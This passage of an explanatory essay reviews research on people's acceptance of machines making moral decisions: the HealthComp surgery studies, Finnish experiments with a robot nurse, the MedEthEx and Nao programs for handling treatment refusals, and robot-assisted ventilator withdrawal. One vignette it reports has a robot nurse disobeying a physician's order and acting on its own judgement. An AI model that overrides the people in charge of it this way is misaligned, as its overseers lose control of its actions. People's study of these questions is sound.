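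The advantage disappeared when each participant rated only one decider. Bigman and Gray told all participants that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then described either HealthComp or Dr. Jones as having a success rate of 75% or 95%. The higher rate did not reliably change the permissibility ratings. HealthComp with a 95% rate scored 2.63 and Dr. Jones with a 75% rate scored 2.94, a difference that could have arisen by chance.

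Bigman and Gray see this as a sign of how hard the aversion is to overcome. But the higher success rate did not raise the doctor's average rating either, which was 2.94 at the 75% rate and 2.94 across both rates together. Participants may have paid little attention to a percentage when nothing prompted them to compare it with another. The two tasks also measure different things. Someone can choose HealthComp because they think it gives Jason the better chance, while disapproving of anyone who operates on a child without his parents' consent.

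### Minds that think and minds that feel

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to mind perception, the degree to which people see something as having a mind. They divide it into agency, the capacity to think, plan and act on intentions, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear and happiness. In the study where Jason recovers, participants rated HealthComp 2.51 out of 5 for agency and 1.26 for experience, and Dr. Jones 4.36 and 4.03. Bigman and Gray argue that people prefer the doctor because they expect anyone who makes moral decisions to have both capacities.

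They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups could run through some third variable. HealthComp scored 1.85 points lower than Dr. Jones on agency. Bigman and Gray's coefficients imply that, among people who read about the same decider and gave it the same score for experience, each extra point of agency went with about 0.355 extra points of permissibility. Multiplying the two gives

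1.85 × 0.355 ≈ 0.66,

so perceived agency could account for 0.66 of the 0.72-point gap. The same calculation for experience gives 0.36, but this was not reliably different from zero. The remainder is −0.30, which means that HealthComp would score slightly higher than the doctor if people saw their minds as equal, though that figure is not reliable either. The three parts add up to 0.72.

When Jason died, both agency and experience were significant. This may be because Bigman and Gray had told those participants that HealthComp lacked compassion, or because people look for feeling in a decision-maker mainly when something goes wrong. The two studies don't show which explanation is right.

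A mediation analysis can show that the data fit an explanation, but not that the explanation is true. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned the decider, but they could not randomly assign how much mind each participant saw in it. Participants who already disliked the idea of a computer deciding on Jason's surgery might have rated its ability to think lower as a result. This is more plausible because participants in the surgery and drone studies rated permissibility before mind. Bigman and Gray reversed the order in the parole study and found a similar pattern, which is some evidence against this possibility. However, a general distrust of computers would lower both ratings in either order.

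Nearly everyone rated the machines' ability to feel ("experience") close to 1, the lowest possible score, and the human deciders' much higher. This also makes it hard to separate the effect of being unable to feel from the effect of being a machine.

An experiment that varies the decider's perceived mind but keeps the decider the same gives better evidence. Bigman and Gray did this with the colonel. He scored 3.27 when they described him as high in agency and 2.71 when they described him as low, and for experience the scores were 3.24 and 2.76. So perceived mind does affect who people think may decide. But each difference is about half a point, compared with 1.63 between the colonel and CompNet. A colonel who is poor at thinking is also a bad officer, so people might object to him because they expect mistakes.

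### Why an emotional voice did not help

Bigman and Gray also tried to change how people saw the machine. All 240 participants in this study read that HealthComp would decide about Jason and then heard a recording of it. In one version it spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, and in the other it spoke expressively and said it did. The expressive version raised its score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but the permissibility rating rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be chance.

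Bigman and Gray suggest that two effects cancelled out. According to their mediation analysis, the expressive voice made HealthComp seem more able to think and feel, which raised its permissibility rating, but something else about the voice lowered it by nearly as much. They suspect the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a machine seems almost human, but they did not measure unease.

The manipulation may also have been too weak. A score of 1.95 is still about two points below Dr. Jones's, so participants mostly didn't believe the machine's claim to have feelings. Similarly, in PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, a researcher on a later study of chatbots reports that a warmer conversational style did not automatically make people credit a chatbot with moral emotions. Whether the chatbot's tone suited its moral choice mattered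 more. Physical appearance may work better than claims about emotions, since *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites an experiment in which people judged human-looking robots more like they judge humans.

The failure of the voice therefore does not refute the theory. But it means that nobody in these studies made a machine more acceptable by giving it more of a mind, which is the evidence most needed to support the theory.

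### A good outcome and a justified decision

"People are averse to machines making moral decisions" is a strong summary of a difference of 0.72 points. HealthComp's score of 2.71 is closer to neutral than to outright rejection. Dr. Jones scored only a little above neutral after a success (3.43) and below neutral after Jason's death, whereas human drivers scored 4.33. Much of the disapproval therefore seems to be about taking a 5% risk with a child's life without asking his parents, whoever decides.

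The two groups' ratings also overlapped a great deal. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the doctor's story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the computer's story about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if the groups did not differ.

Bigman and Gray acknowledge that their samples were limited. They recruited people in the US and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and usually paid them 20 or 30 cents. They suggest that people in Japan, for example, might be more accepting because they are more used to robots. The participants also judged someone else's emergency, and might have answered differently about their own child. People may have a similar aversion to machines making non-moral decisions, which Bigman and Gray did not test.

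The more serious problem is that the decision to operate may not have been justified even if the operation succeeds. Suppose we value Jason's life after a full recovery at 1, his death at 0 and his life with paralysis at *v*. If the operation always works when it doesn't kill him, its expected value is 0.95, so operating is the better choice only if *v* is below 0.95. Someone who puts *v* at 0.97 would not operate. Normally Jason's parents would make that judgement. Participants never learned what value HealthComp used, or where it came from.

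Bigman and Gray kept the outcome the same for the computer and the doctor, but they did not tell participants that the decision was right or ask them whether it was. Some participants may have thought that HealthComp got lucky and that Dr. Jones, who could examine Jason and talk to colleagues, had good reasons. The study with the 95% success rate comes closest to describing a machine that decides well, and when people could compare the machine with the doctor, most chose the machine.

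The wording of the questions also matters, because participants rated whether HealthComp should make "these decisions", in the plural. A person could be glad that it operated on Jason and still not want it to decide about the next child. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found this kind of caution about AI systems that give moral advice. Even when participants agreed with the AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

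### Other reasons to prefer the doctor

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews some explanations that do not depend on the machine lacking a mind. One is "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine overlooks what is special about each person. On this view, people worry that the 5% risk is right for children in general but wrong for Jason, who may have a weak heart or an unusual injury that they expect a doctor to notice. In terms of the threshold rule, they doubt that *p* is the right probability for him.

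This worry fits a computer that works from statistics. It could explain why a 95% success rate did not impress people who rated HealthComp alone, since an average is little help in judging one child's case. But it doesn't explain why the doctor's rating did not rise either. If the worry were very strong, it should also have stopped most people from choosing HealthComp when they could compare the two rates.

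In 2022, Dietvorst and Bartels argued instead that people object to algorithms making moral decisions because they expect algorithms to weigh only consequences and think morality involves more than that. Myers and Everett's results support part of this. In four studies with 2,604 participants, people expected AI to make utilitarian decisions, which aim at the most good overall, and they trusted advisers who reasoned that way less. But they trusted human advisers less for it too, and were also averse to AI advisers in general.

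The explanation fits the drone case better than Jason's. CompNet puts bystanders at risk to kill a terrorist, a trade that a deontologist may reject, whereas HealthComp risks Jason's life for his own benefit. Still, people may assume that a machine that considers only results would ignore his parents' lack of consent, while a doctor would at least hesitate. The gap is more than twice as large in the drone study that combines both outcomes as it is for Jason's recovery. Dietvorst and Bartels might predict this, but the two stories differ in many other ways.

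Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found across five studies that people rated AI more favourably than humans when its task was to uphold moral rules that people had already settled. An AI that checks suppliers for forced labour, for example, does not decide whether forced labour is wrong. Participants apparently preferred the AI because they suspected humans, but not the AI, of ulterior motives such as money or status.

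If that is right, people object mainly to machines that exercise discretion. This would help explain why a defibrillator causes so little protest, since it applies criteria that its wearer or her doctors accepted beforehand. HealthComp has no rule for deciding whether a chance of walking is worth a 5% risk of death. A hospital could test the idea by telling people that HealthComp was following a policy that parents and surgeons had agreed on. Nyilasy and colleagues studied consumers and businesses, though, so their result may not apply to a child's surgery.

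Accountability may also matter. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about samples from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI. Risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability between the items. Among uses by organisations, such as hospitals and courts, people were less accepting of those that seemed to reduce accountability.

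That figure has the same weakness as Bigman and Gray's mediation analysis, because people may tick "risky" and "unnatural" simply because they dislike a use. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues measured each use's qualities by giving equal weight to people who accepted it and people who rejected it. The prediction fell to 47%, which is still substantial. No single quality explained everything, and several probably matter in Jason's case too. Perceived mind may partly stand in for these qualities, since an agent that can't think well is risky and one that can't feel seems an unnatural judge of a child's future.

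### Has the aversion weakened since 2018?

Bigman and Gray ran their studies years before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. If people's aversion to machines making these decisions came from unfamiliarity with AI, it should have faded by now.

In Switzerland, opposition to AI decisions grew between 2022 and 2023. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and a similar number in mid-2023 about seven decisions, including whether to stop a patient's therapy. Across all seven, the share of answers that called an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share that wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Only about 3% found it acceptable for AI to stop therapy without human oversight, close to the 4% who had chosen HealthComp. Two surveys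 can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change, and AI has changed a lot since 2023.

For *Changes in the acceptance of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Suzuki, Tamori and colleagues (2026) used the same questionnaire in Japan in 2018 and 2025. They defined medical AI as AI that chooses diagnoses and treatments without a physician. The public's willingness to use it went from 3.23 to 3.35 out of 5, and physicians' from 3.43 to 3.54, but neither change was statistically significant. Both groups were already slightly willing in 2018, which gives some support to Bigman and Gray's guess about Japan. However, the question was not about life and death, and a person might let AI treat a sore throat but still not want it to decide about Jason.

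Recent surveys of Americans and of patients show the same reluctance to let AI take the lead:

- In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 63% of 524 US adults put most trust in a diagnosis that a doctor makes alone. Another 27% preferred a doctor who then asks AI for a second opinion, and 8% preferred AI to go first with a doctor checking.
- *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* reports that 78% of respondents expected AI to be useful in healthcare, but only 23% would trust a computer to make medical decisions, while 50% would not.
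- For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of US patient advisory councils rated the idea of AI making treatment decisions by itself at 1.38 out of 5. This is a very small and highly educated group.

People may be especially reluctant to let a computer decide on surgery. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for an experiment on facial surgery, summarises earlier surveys in which people trusted AI least for surgical uses and were comfortable with it only if a physician supervised the final decision. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, found more generally that people avoid algorithms more often when the consequences are more serious.

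In Eriksson and colleagues' sample, people with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, but the correlation was only 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5% of the variation between people. People who already like AI probably also use it more. The aversion to delegating medical decisions does not seem to have weakened much, if at all. None of these surveys repeated Jason's story, so we can't tell from them how HealthComp would score today.

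Results differ when people have to make a hard decision themselves. In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, Hüholt and Szech offered a choice between a donation for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and a donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the choice, to an AI in some groups and to another participant in others. The choice was hypothetical for some participants in the second experiment; for everyone else, the experimenters paid out one donation in ten. Participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI.

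Hüholt and Szech think people wanted to get rid of the responsibility and talked themselves into trusting the AI. Participants rated its moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. But the human alternative was only another participant, so the result does not show that people would choose an AI over a surgeon. It does suggest that Dr. Jones might be keener to leave the decision to HealthComp than Jason's parents would be.

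A machine that only advises may also have more influence than it appears to. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites several studies in which people found moral advice from AI more balanced or empathetic than advice from humans, but were still reluctant to let machines decide. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations with reasons swayed people's moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other humans did, while recommendations without reasons had less effect. Most people who preferred Dr. Jones to decide wanted him to get HealthComp's advice first. If HealthComp gives good reasons for its advice, he may usually follow it.

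## A robot nurse and a patient who refuses medicine

Jason was a child, so consent had to come from his parents, who had not given it. The man beside the pump is an adult who refuses the drug himself, knowing he will die without it. Psychologists have asked people what they think of a robot that overrides a patient's refusal. A computer scientist and a philosopher have programmed a robot to respond when a patient refuses.

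### Force from a human nurse and from a robot

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) studied the question in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* with a single story. In a Finnish hospital in 2035, a patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told a nurse called Lena that the patient must have it, but Lena knows from experience that it isn't absolutely necessary. Lena, who is a robot in some versions of the story, either forces the patient to take it or disobeys and leaves the patient alone.

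An anthropologist first read the version with the forceful robot to 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. The most common reaction was aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many were so focused on this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. They disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought force from a human was worse, because a human knows what she is doing. Many others said that a human could at least explain the order or ask the doctor about it. One 85-year-old man preferred to trust someone "who's a mammal like me". Two-thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible, and many insisted that the robot was not.

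The researchers then recruited 2,103 people for four experiments (the paper's abstract gives 2,150). Each participant read one version of the story and rated ten statements about the nurse's action from 1 to 7, for example that it was morally right, necessary or inhumane. The nurse's score is the average of the ten ratings, with those for negative statements reversed. The robot scored lower than the human in every experiment when Lena used force, but no worse in any of them when Lena respected the refusal.

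| Where | People analysed | What else varied | Robot's shortfall when it used force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Online | 981 | Lena is competent, or makes constant mistakes | 0.58 and 0.68 |
| Library in Helsinki | 267 | Next day the patient is unchanged, or dies | 0.56 and 0.70 |
| Online | 500 | The chief physician is a human, or an AI | About 0.7 |

The paper gives 1.44 for the last experiment, but that figure seems to be the sum of the gaps under the human and the AI physician. A single gap of that size would have produced a much larger test statistic.

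The published statistics also imply that force lowered the robot's score by roughly 0.8 to 1.6 points, depending on the experiment, and the human nurse's by only 0.1 to 0.5. The University of Helsinki's summary of the research, *Can robots have morals?*, goes further and describes the human's use of force as accepted.

### Competence, luck and the chain of command

The three later experiments each tested a possible explanation for the gap. The first online experiment tested whether people assumed that a robot would be a clumsy nurse. Some participants read that Lena's colleagues praised her precision, and others read that she kept making mistakes. Competent nurses scored higher overall, but even a competent robot scored 0.58 points lower than a competent human when it used force.

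People preferred a competent human nurse to respect the refusal, but they rated an incompetent one 0.35 points higher when she obeyed the doctor and used force. Presumably they thought that a nurse who keeps making mistakes should not overrule a physician. They never preferred that an incompetent robot obey. Laakasuo and colleagues found the same reversal for the human nurse in an extra study with 403 people, in which coworkers either liked or disliked Lena. However, the disliked robot's only faults were a weak battery and constant software updates, which have little to do with its moral judgement.

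To test the effect of luck, some versions of the Helsinki experiment had the patient die of a sudden illness the next day. Ratings fell whatever Lena had done, much as participants in Aiyer and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to a physician whose patient died in an operation. The robot was still rated lower than the human nurse by about the same amount. According to the University of Helsinki, participants also held the human nurse more responsible than the robot for the death, although nothing in the story connected the death to the medicine.

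The last experiment replaced the chief physician with an AI. If people objected to forced medication because too few humans were involved, they should have rated an AI physician with a robot nurse especially badly, but the gap didn't widen reliably. People approved more of disobedience when the order came from an AI, and most of all when the nurse was a robot.

In this story, the robot that uses force is following a human doctor's order, while the robot that holds back acts on its own judgement, against the person in charge. Participants preferred the robot that held back, so they were not objecting simply to a machine making the decision. Bigman and Gray had instead asked whether a machine should make such decisions at all.

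Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people may tolerate disobedience more in a robot than in a nurse, since holding back always meant disobeying. The wording may also matter, because the human Lena "decides" and relies on experience, while the robot "calculates" and relies on a database.

The story also differs greatly from the case of the man beside the pump. Lena's patient can do without the medicine, so not giving it is close to the right medical decision as well as the respectful one. Participants never learned whether the patient was able to make the decision. These details probably matter, because in an earlier study by Vanderelst and Willems that the paper cites, people's ratings of a care robot depended on how ill the patient was and on whether the robot repeated a request or used force.

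### A nurse who insists

Another team adapted the story for 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, and removed the use of force. A woman with a physical illness and a clear mind refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, again a nurse or a robot, explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Lena then either respects the patient's decision or says that she does not accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine.

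Participants again rated respecting the patient's refusal higher than insisting, by 5.16 to 4.54 out of 7. But this time there was no asymmetry effect, as the robot that insisted scored no worse than the human who did. The obvious explanation is that nobody used force. Another is that the robot gave its reasons, which residents of the Finnish care homes feared a robot could not do. A third is that the human nurse in the story also follows instructions from an AI system, which makes the two versions more alike. An experiment that changed only the use of force could test the first explanation.

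Lena seemed much less warm when she insisted than when she gave way (3.39 against 4.88), but slightly more competent (5.14 against 4.83) and slightly more trustworthy (5.37 against 5.11). The researchers measured warmth with words such as "kind" and "friendly", and trustworthiness with "reliable", "sincere" and "honest". A nurse who keeps insisting that a medicine matters isn't being friendly, but she evidently means what she says, and she may seem less convinced if she gives way at once. The difference in trust appeared only when Lena had talked about the benefits of the medicine. When she had talked about the harm of refusing it, both endings scored the same for trustworthiness, perhaps because a warning followed by an order sounds like a threat.

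The effect on trust is about a sixth of the effect on warmth, which is too small to justify building a pushy robot. People can also call a nurse reliable without wanting her to overrule them. The participants came from the researchers' social networks and acquaintances, and the team excluded 317 of the original 841 for incomplete answers or a failed attention check.

### How a program learned when to accept a refusal

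Programmers cannot tell from average ratings what a robot should do with the next patient. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to derive a rule from the judgement of ethicists. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. For example, people should keep their promises, but they may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross gave no method other than intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing.

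Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a program called MedEthEx that advises on a single kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommends. The worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program compares the two options on three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles:

- **Avoiding harm** runs from −2, if the option will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
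- **Doing good** runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, according to how much the option improves the patient's quality of life or gives up an improvement.
- **Respecting autonomy** is −1 for trying again. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 if not.

A fully autonomous refusal has to meet three conditions. The patient must understand the situation and the likely consequences of refusing. Outside pressures, such as relatives or a lack of money, must not be driving the decision. The decision also must not result from pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears and values that will probably change.

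Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues gave the program the answers to four of them, relying on the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on their own ethicist. In each pair of scores below, the first is for trying again and the second is for accepting the refusal.

| Case | Harm | Good | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
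| A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
| A patient with a passing virus believes false rumours about a medicine for the symptoms | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
| A patient with incurable cancer refuses a few more months of life because he has convinced himself he is healthy | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
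| A depressed patient refuses safe surgery on a facial growth that has ruined his social life | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

The program then used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for rules that fit every correct answer and no incorrect one. It subtracted one option's scores from the other's and found four rules. One option beats the other if at least one of these is true:

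- It scores at least 3 higher on autonomy.
- It scores at least 1 higher on harm, and at most 2 lower on autonomy.
- It scores at least 3 higher on doing good, and at most 2 lower on autonomy.
- It scores at most 1 lower on harm, at most 3 lower on doing good and at most 1 lower on autonomy.

The program inferred from the ethicists' answers that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or to the loss of a large benefit. Otherwise, she should accept it. The ethicists had not stated this principle, which the program could then apply to the other 14 cases. The principle also gives some support to Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good, since a smaller difference in harm than in benefit is enough to justify challenging a refusal.

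### A refused injection

Suppose the nurse uses MedEthEx to decide what to do about the man who refuses the pump's drug. He will die without it, so trying again scores +2 for harm and +2 for doing good, and accepting scores −2 for each. He understands his situation and nobody is pressing him, so accepting scores +2 for autonomy and trying again scores −1. Accepting is therefore 4 points behind on harm, 4 behind on doing good and 3 ahead on autonomy. Under the first rule, the 3-point lead on autonomy is enough, so the nurse should accept his decision and let him die. The program's advice on informed refusals is deontological because no score for harm could change it.

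Now suppose he has a high fever and thinks the drug is poison. The only change is that accepting his refusal now scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2, which puts it only 2 points ahead on autonomy. Trying again is 4 points ahead on harm, which is enough under the second rule, so the nurse should go back and talk to him. The advice about a dying man thus depends on a single point, which is set by how the nurse has read his state of mind.

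The scores are also based on the assumption that trying again will work. If there is only a one in five chance of persuading him, the expected score for harm when she tries again is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.2, which is 0.8 better than accepting his refusal. The difference for doing good is the same. Neither is large enough to justify another attempt, and the fourth rule now favours accepting. The nurse would give up on a feverish, dying man because he is hard to persuade, even though another conversation would take very little effort.

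### The robot that reminds, waits or alerts

In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) saw the adviser as a first step towards machines that deal with patients directly. The Andersons took the next step with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They explain in their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* that Nao can find a patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email a supervisor, typically a doctor. They believed Nao was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

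The doctor enters five things: when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how long before that benefit is lost. Nao uses these to calculate how far each option satisfies or violates its three duties, and recalculates as time passes. At first it waits. It reminds the patient once reminding would satisfy the duties better than waiting. It alerts the doctor only if the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. Reminding too often or alerting too soon would violate its duty to respect the patient's autonomy.

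Suppose an injection is due at ten in the morning, and missing it would do the maximum harm of 2 after eight hours. If the harm grows steadily, it rises by 0.25 an hour. A robot that reminds the patient when harm reaches 0.5 and emails the doctor when it reaches 1 (thresholds invented for this example) would return with the reminder at noon and send the email at two. For the man beside the pump, who has only minutes, both would come almost at once.

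MedEthEx, the adviser, recommends challenging a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous. But as the Andersons state Nao's principle, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would give up a large benefit, and they assume that the patient is competent. None of the robot's five inputs concerns the patient's reasons, so a man with settled religious objections would get the same reminders and the same email as one who had misread the label. That is tolerable as long as the robot can only remind him and contact the doctor.

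### Who sets the scores, and what if experts disagree?

MedEthEx bases its scores on the health worker's answers to a series of questions, not on its own examination of the patient, so she still has to make the hardest judgement, whether the refusal is fully autonomous. Two honest nurses could disagree about it. The definition of full autonomy excludes "irrational fears or values", and a nurse who considers the religious patient's beliefs irrational might enter +1 where the ethicists entered +2, in which case MedEthEx would recommend that she keep trying to change the patient's mind.

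A later program, described in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It combines several weighted factors, including whether the patient is capable of deciding, into an autonomy value between 0 and 1. That value affects whether the program advises following the patient's wishes. One small disagreement is then less likely to reverse the advice, but someone still has to tell the program whether the patient is capable of deciding.

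The method also needs ethicists to agree, since it can only learn from cases with an accepted answer. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) think there will be enough such cases, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. The Finnish experiments offer modest support, as participants objected to force much more clearly when a robot used it. But participants in Brazil and Portugal made no such distinction, and low average approval doesn't show that people agree.

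Anderson and Anderson later built GenEth, a program that derives principles for other kinds of dilemma through dialogue with ethicists. They checked its principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the program's choices with those of ethicists. A good result means that the program has learned what ethicists think, including any mistakes they share.

The Andersons say in Scientific American that machines should not make autonomous decisions in cases where ethicists disagree. A machine that only gives advice can follow this rule by handing the question back to its user. A pump connected to a dying patient cannot follow it unless someone is there to take over, because the patient dies if the pump does nothing. If experts disagree about whether to inject, barring the pump from acting amounts to siding with those who would not inject.

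### From a reminder to an injection by force

Anderson and colleagues explain that the autonomy score never reaches −2 because nobody in their dilemma forces treatment on the patient. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, likewise claim only that a machine can learn and follow a principle "at least in a limited domain".

Suppose a programmer goes outside that domain by adding force as an option for the feverish man, with −2 for autonomy and +2 for both avoiding harm and doing good. Accepting his refusal then scores 3 points higher than force on autonomy, which is enough under the first rule, so the robot should let a delirious man die. No ethicist gave the program that answer; it learned that a 3-point lead is enough from a case in which the patient's refusal was fully autonomous, whereas here the lead arises because force scores so badly on autonomy.

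Comparing force with trying again gives an even worse result. If both are scored as certain to work, they are equal on harm and on doing good and differ by 1 on autonomy, so under the fourth rule each option beats the other. Such combinations of scores never occur in the 18 cases, so this is not a fault in MedEthEx as an adviser. But a designer could not turn it into a robot that injects people by force just by adding an option, because ethicists would have to judge a new set of cases about force and agree on them.

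### When doctors may override a refusal

In medical ethics, doctors must respect an adult's refusal of treatment, even if the patient will die. The main exception is a patient who lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to make this particular decision at this time. A patient may be able to choose her lunch but not to decide about surgery, or be confused at night and clear-headed in the morning. Doctors usually look for four abilities: understanding the facts, recognising that they apply to oneself, reasoning about the options and communicating a choice. In England and Wales, the law presumes that adults have capacity and does not treat an unwise choice as proof that they lack it.

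Capacity is a lower standard than the full autonomy that MedEthEx checks for. The depressed man with the facial growth may well have capacity. His surgeon has good reason to argue with him, but she can't operate on him against his will.

A lack of capacity does not by itself justify force. Doctors should also ask whether the treatment is needed to prevent serious harm, whether the patient refused it while still capable, whether it can wait until the patient recovers or a relative arrives, and whether something gentler would work. The University of Washington's *Bioethics Tools* has a checklist of similar questions, including how critical and reversible the problem is, how likely treatment is to succeed, and what the patient has been told. If the best course is still unclear, the next step is often to consult an ethics team.

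Many countries also allow some compulsory treatment for mental illness, with safeguards such as a second opinion or a review. Lena's patient is presumably being treated under such a law. But the power to keep someone in hospital does not always include the power to give them every medicine without consent, and force is harder to justify for a medicine they could do without.

### Could a robot tell that the conditions hold?

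A robot could check some of the conditions. It could search the patient's records for an earlier refusal, estimate the risk of waiting, and ask the man to explain in his own words what will happen without the drug. Nao's conversation was limited, but Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes care robots that work with large language models, which can easily hold this kind of conversation. It is harder to find out whether a son has frightened his father into refusing, or whether a belief is long-standing or began with last night's fever. A nurse may know because she has looked after the man for a week, but a robot would know only if it had been there too or someone told it.

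Even a good test of capacity would make many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 patients refuse a life-saving drug and 100 of them lack capacity. A robot that judges capacity correctly nine times out of ten would identify 90 of those 100. It would also wrongly flag 90 of the 900 capable patients, so half of the patients it flagged would have the right to refuse.

If the robot only calls a doctor, this accuracy is excellent, since finding 90 patients who need help is well worth 90 unnecessary visits. If the robot injects by force, consequentialists and deontologists disagree. In the threshold rule for the pump, let *p* now be the probability that the patient lacks capacity, *B* the good done by saving a patient who lacks capacity, and *H* the harm of forcing the drug on a capable patient. If *B* is ten times *H*, the threshold is again about 9%, and with *p* at 50% the robot should inject all 180 patients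 under this rule. A deontologist will reply that the 90 capable patients have a right to refuse, and that saving other people does not justify violating it.

A doctor faces the same uncertainty and also makes mistakes. But unlike in an overdose, the patient is awake, so there is often time to call a doctor, even if only by video. The robot then doesn't have to decide by itself whether the patient has the capacity to refuse.

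The remaining case is a delirious patient who will die within minutes when no doctor can be reached. In an emergency, doctors who are unsure whether a patient is capable of deciding usually treat, because a patient who survives can still refuse later doses. The same reasoning seems to support letting a robot give the injection, provided it can do so without injuring a struggling patient. Whether people would accept this is unknown, because the participants in Finland judged forced medication that the patient did not need.

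The man who refuses the medicine with a clear mind loses consciousness a few minutes later. The monitor then shows the same readings as it did for the woman it was right for the pump to save. His refusal still stands, but the pump will inject him unless someone has recorded the refusal where the software can find it.

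## Machines that let a person die: life support and the rail switch

Once the man who refused the pump's drug is unconscious, the machine should let him die. People may find that harder to accept than a machine saving a life. Psychologists have studied such decisions with two kinds of story. In one, a doctor or a machine switches off a coma patient's life support. In the other, a person or a robot can divert a runaway train so that it kills one miner instead of four.

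### Switching off a ventilator

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people in total. Most of the experiments use a story set in 2051. Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident, and a ventilator keeps him alive. A human doctor or a robot doctor concludes that Andy will most likely never regain consciousness, and either switches off the ventilator or leaves it on.

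Doctors generally accept withdrawing treatment from a patient who will not recover. Some writers call this passive euthanasia, as opposed to active euthanasia, in which a doctor causes death directly, for example with a lethal drug. Participants rated six statements about the decision, such as that the doctor did what was right, on a scale from 1 to 7. The approval score is the average of these ratings.

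The 628 English speakers rated switching off the ventilator 0.76 points higher when the human doctor did it than when the robot did (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.04). That is about 0.6 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Among 301 Czech speakers the gap was 0.52 points (0.14 to 0.90). Neither group rated the human and the robot reliably differently when they left the ventilator on.

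Both groups approved more of switching the ventilator off than of leaving it on. So the robot lost approval for the decision people preferred, while the nursing robot had lost it for the decision they liked less, forcing medicine on a patient. A special dislike of bad decisions by machines can't explain both results.

### An AI that only recommends

In the next two experiments, one doctor or machine recommends switching off Andy's ventilator, and another reconsiders the case and agrees. Laakasuo and colleagues compared a senior physician advising a junior one, an AI advising a junior physician, and an AI advising a robot. The two machines scored 0.81 points lower than the two humans among 285 Finnish speakers and 1.04 points lower among 401 English speakers.

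The published comparisons also imply that approval was lower for a junior physician who followed an AI's recommendation than for one who followed a senior physician's, by about 0.33 points in the Finnish group and 0.50 in the English-speaking group. Getting the recommendation from an AI lowered approval a little under half as much as leaving everything to machines did, though the Finnish difference is too small to be reliable by itself.

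A larger experiment with 1,154 people added a case in which a human advises a robot, and asked everyone to rate both possible endings. Approval for switching the ventilator off was 0.63 points higher with two humans than with two machines. Approval for leaving it on did not fall as machines took over more of the work.

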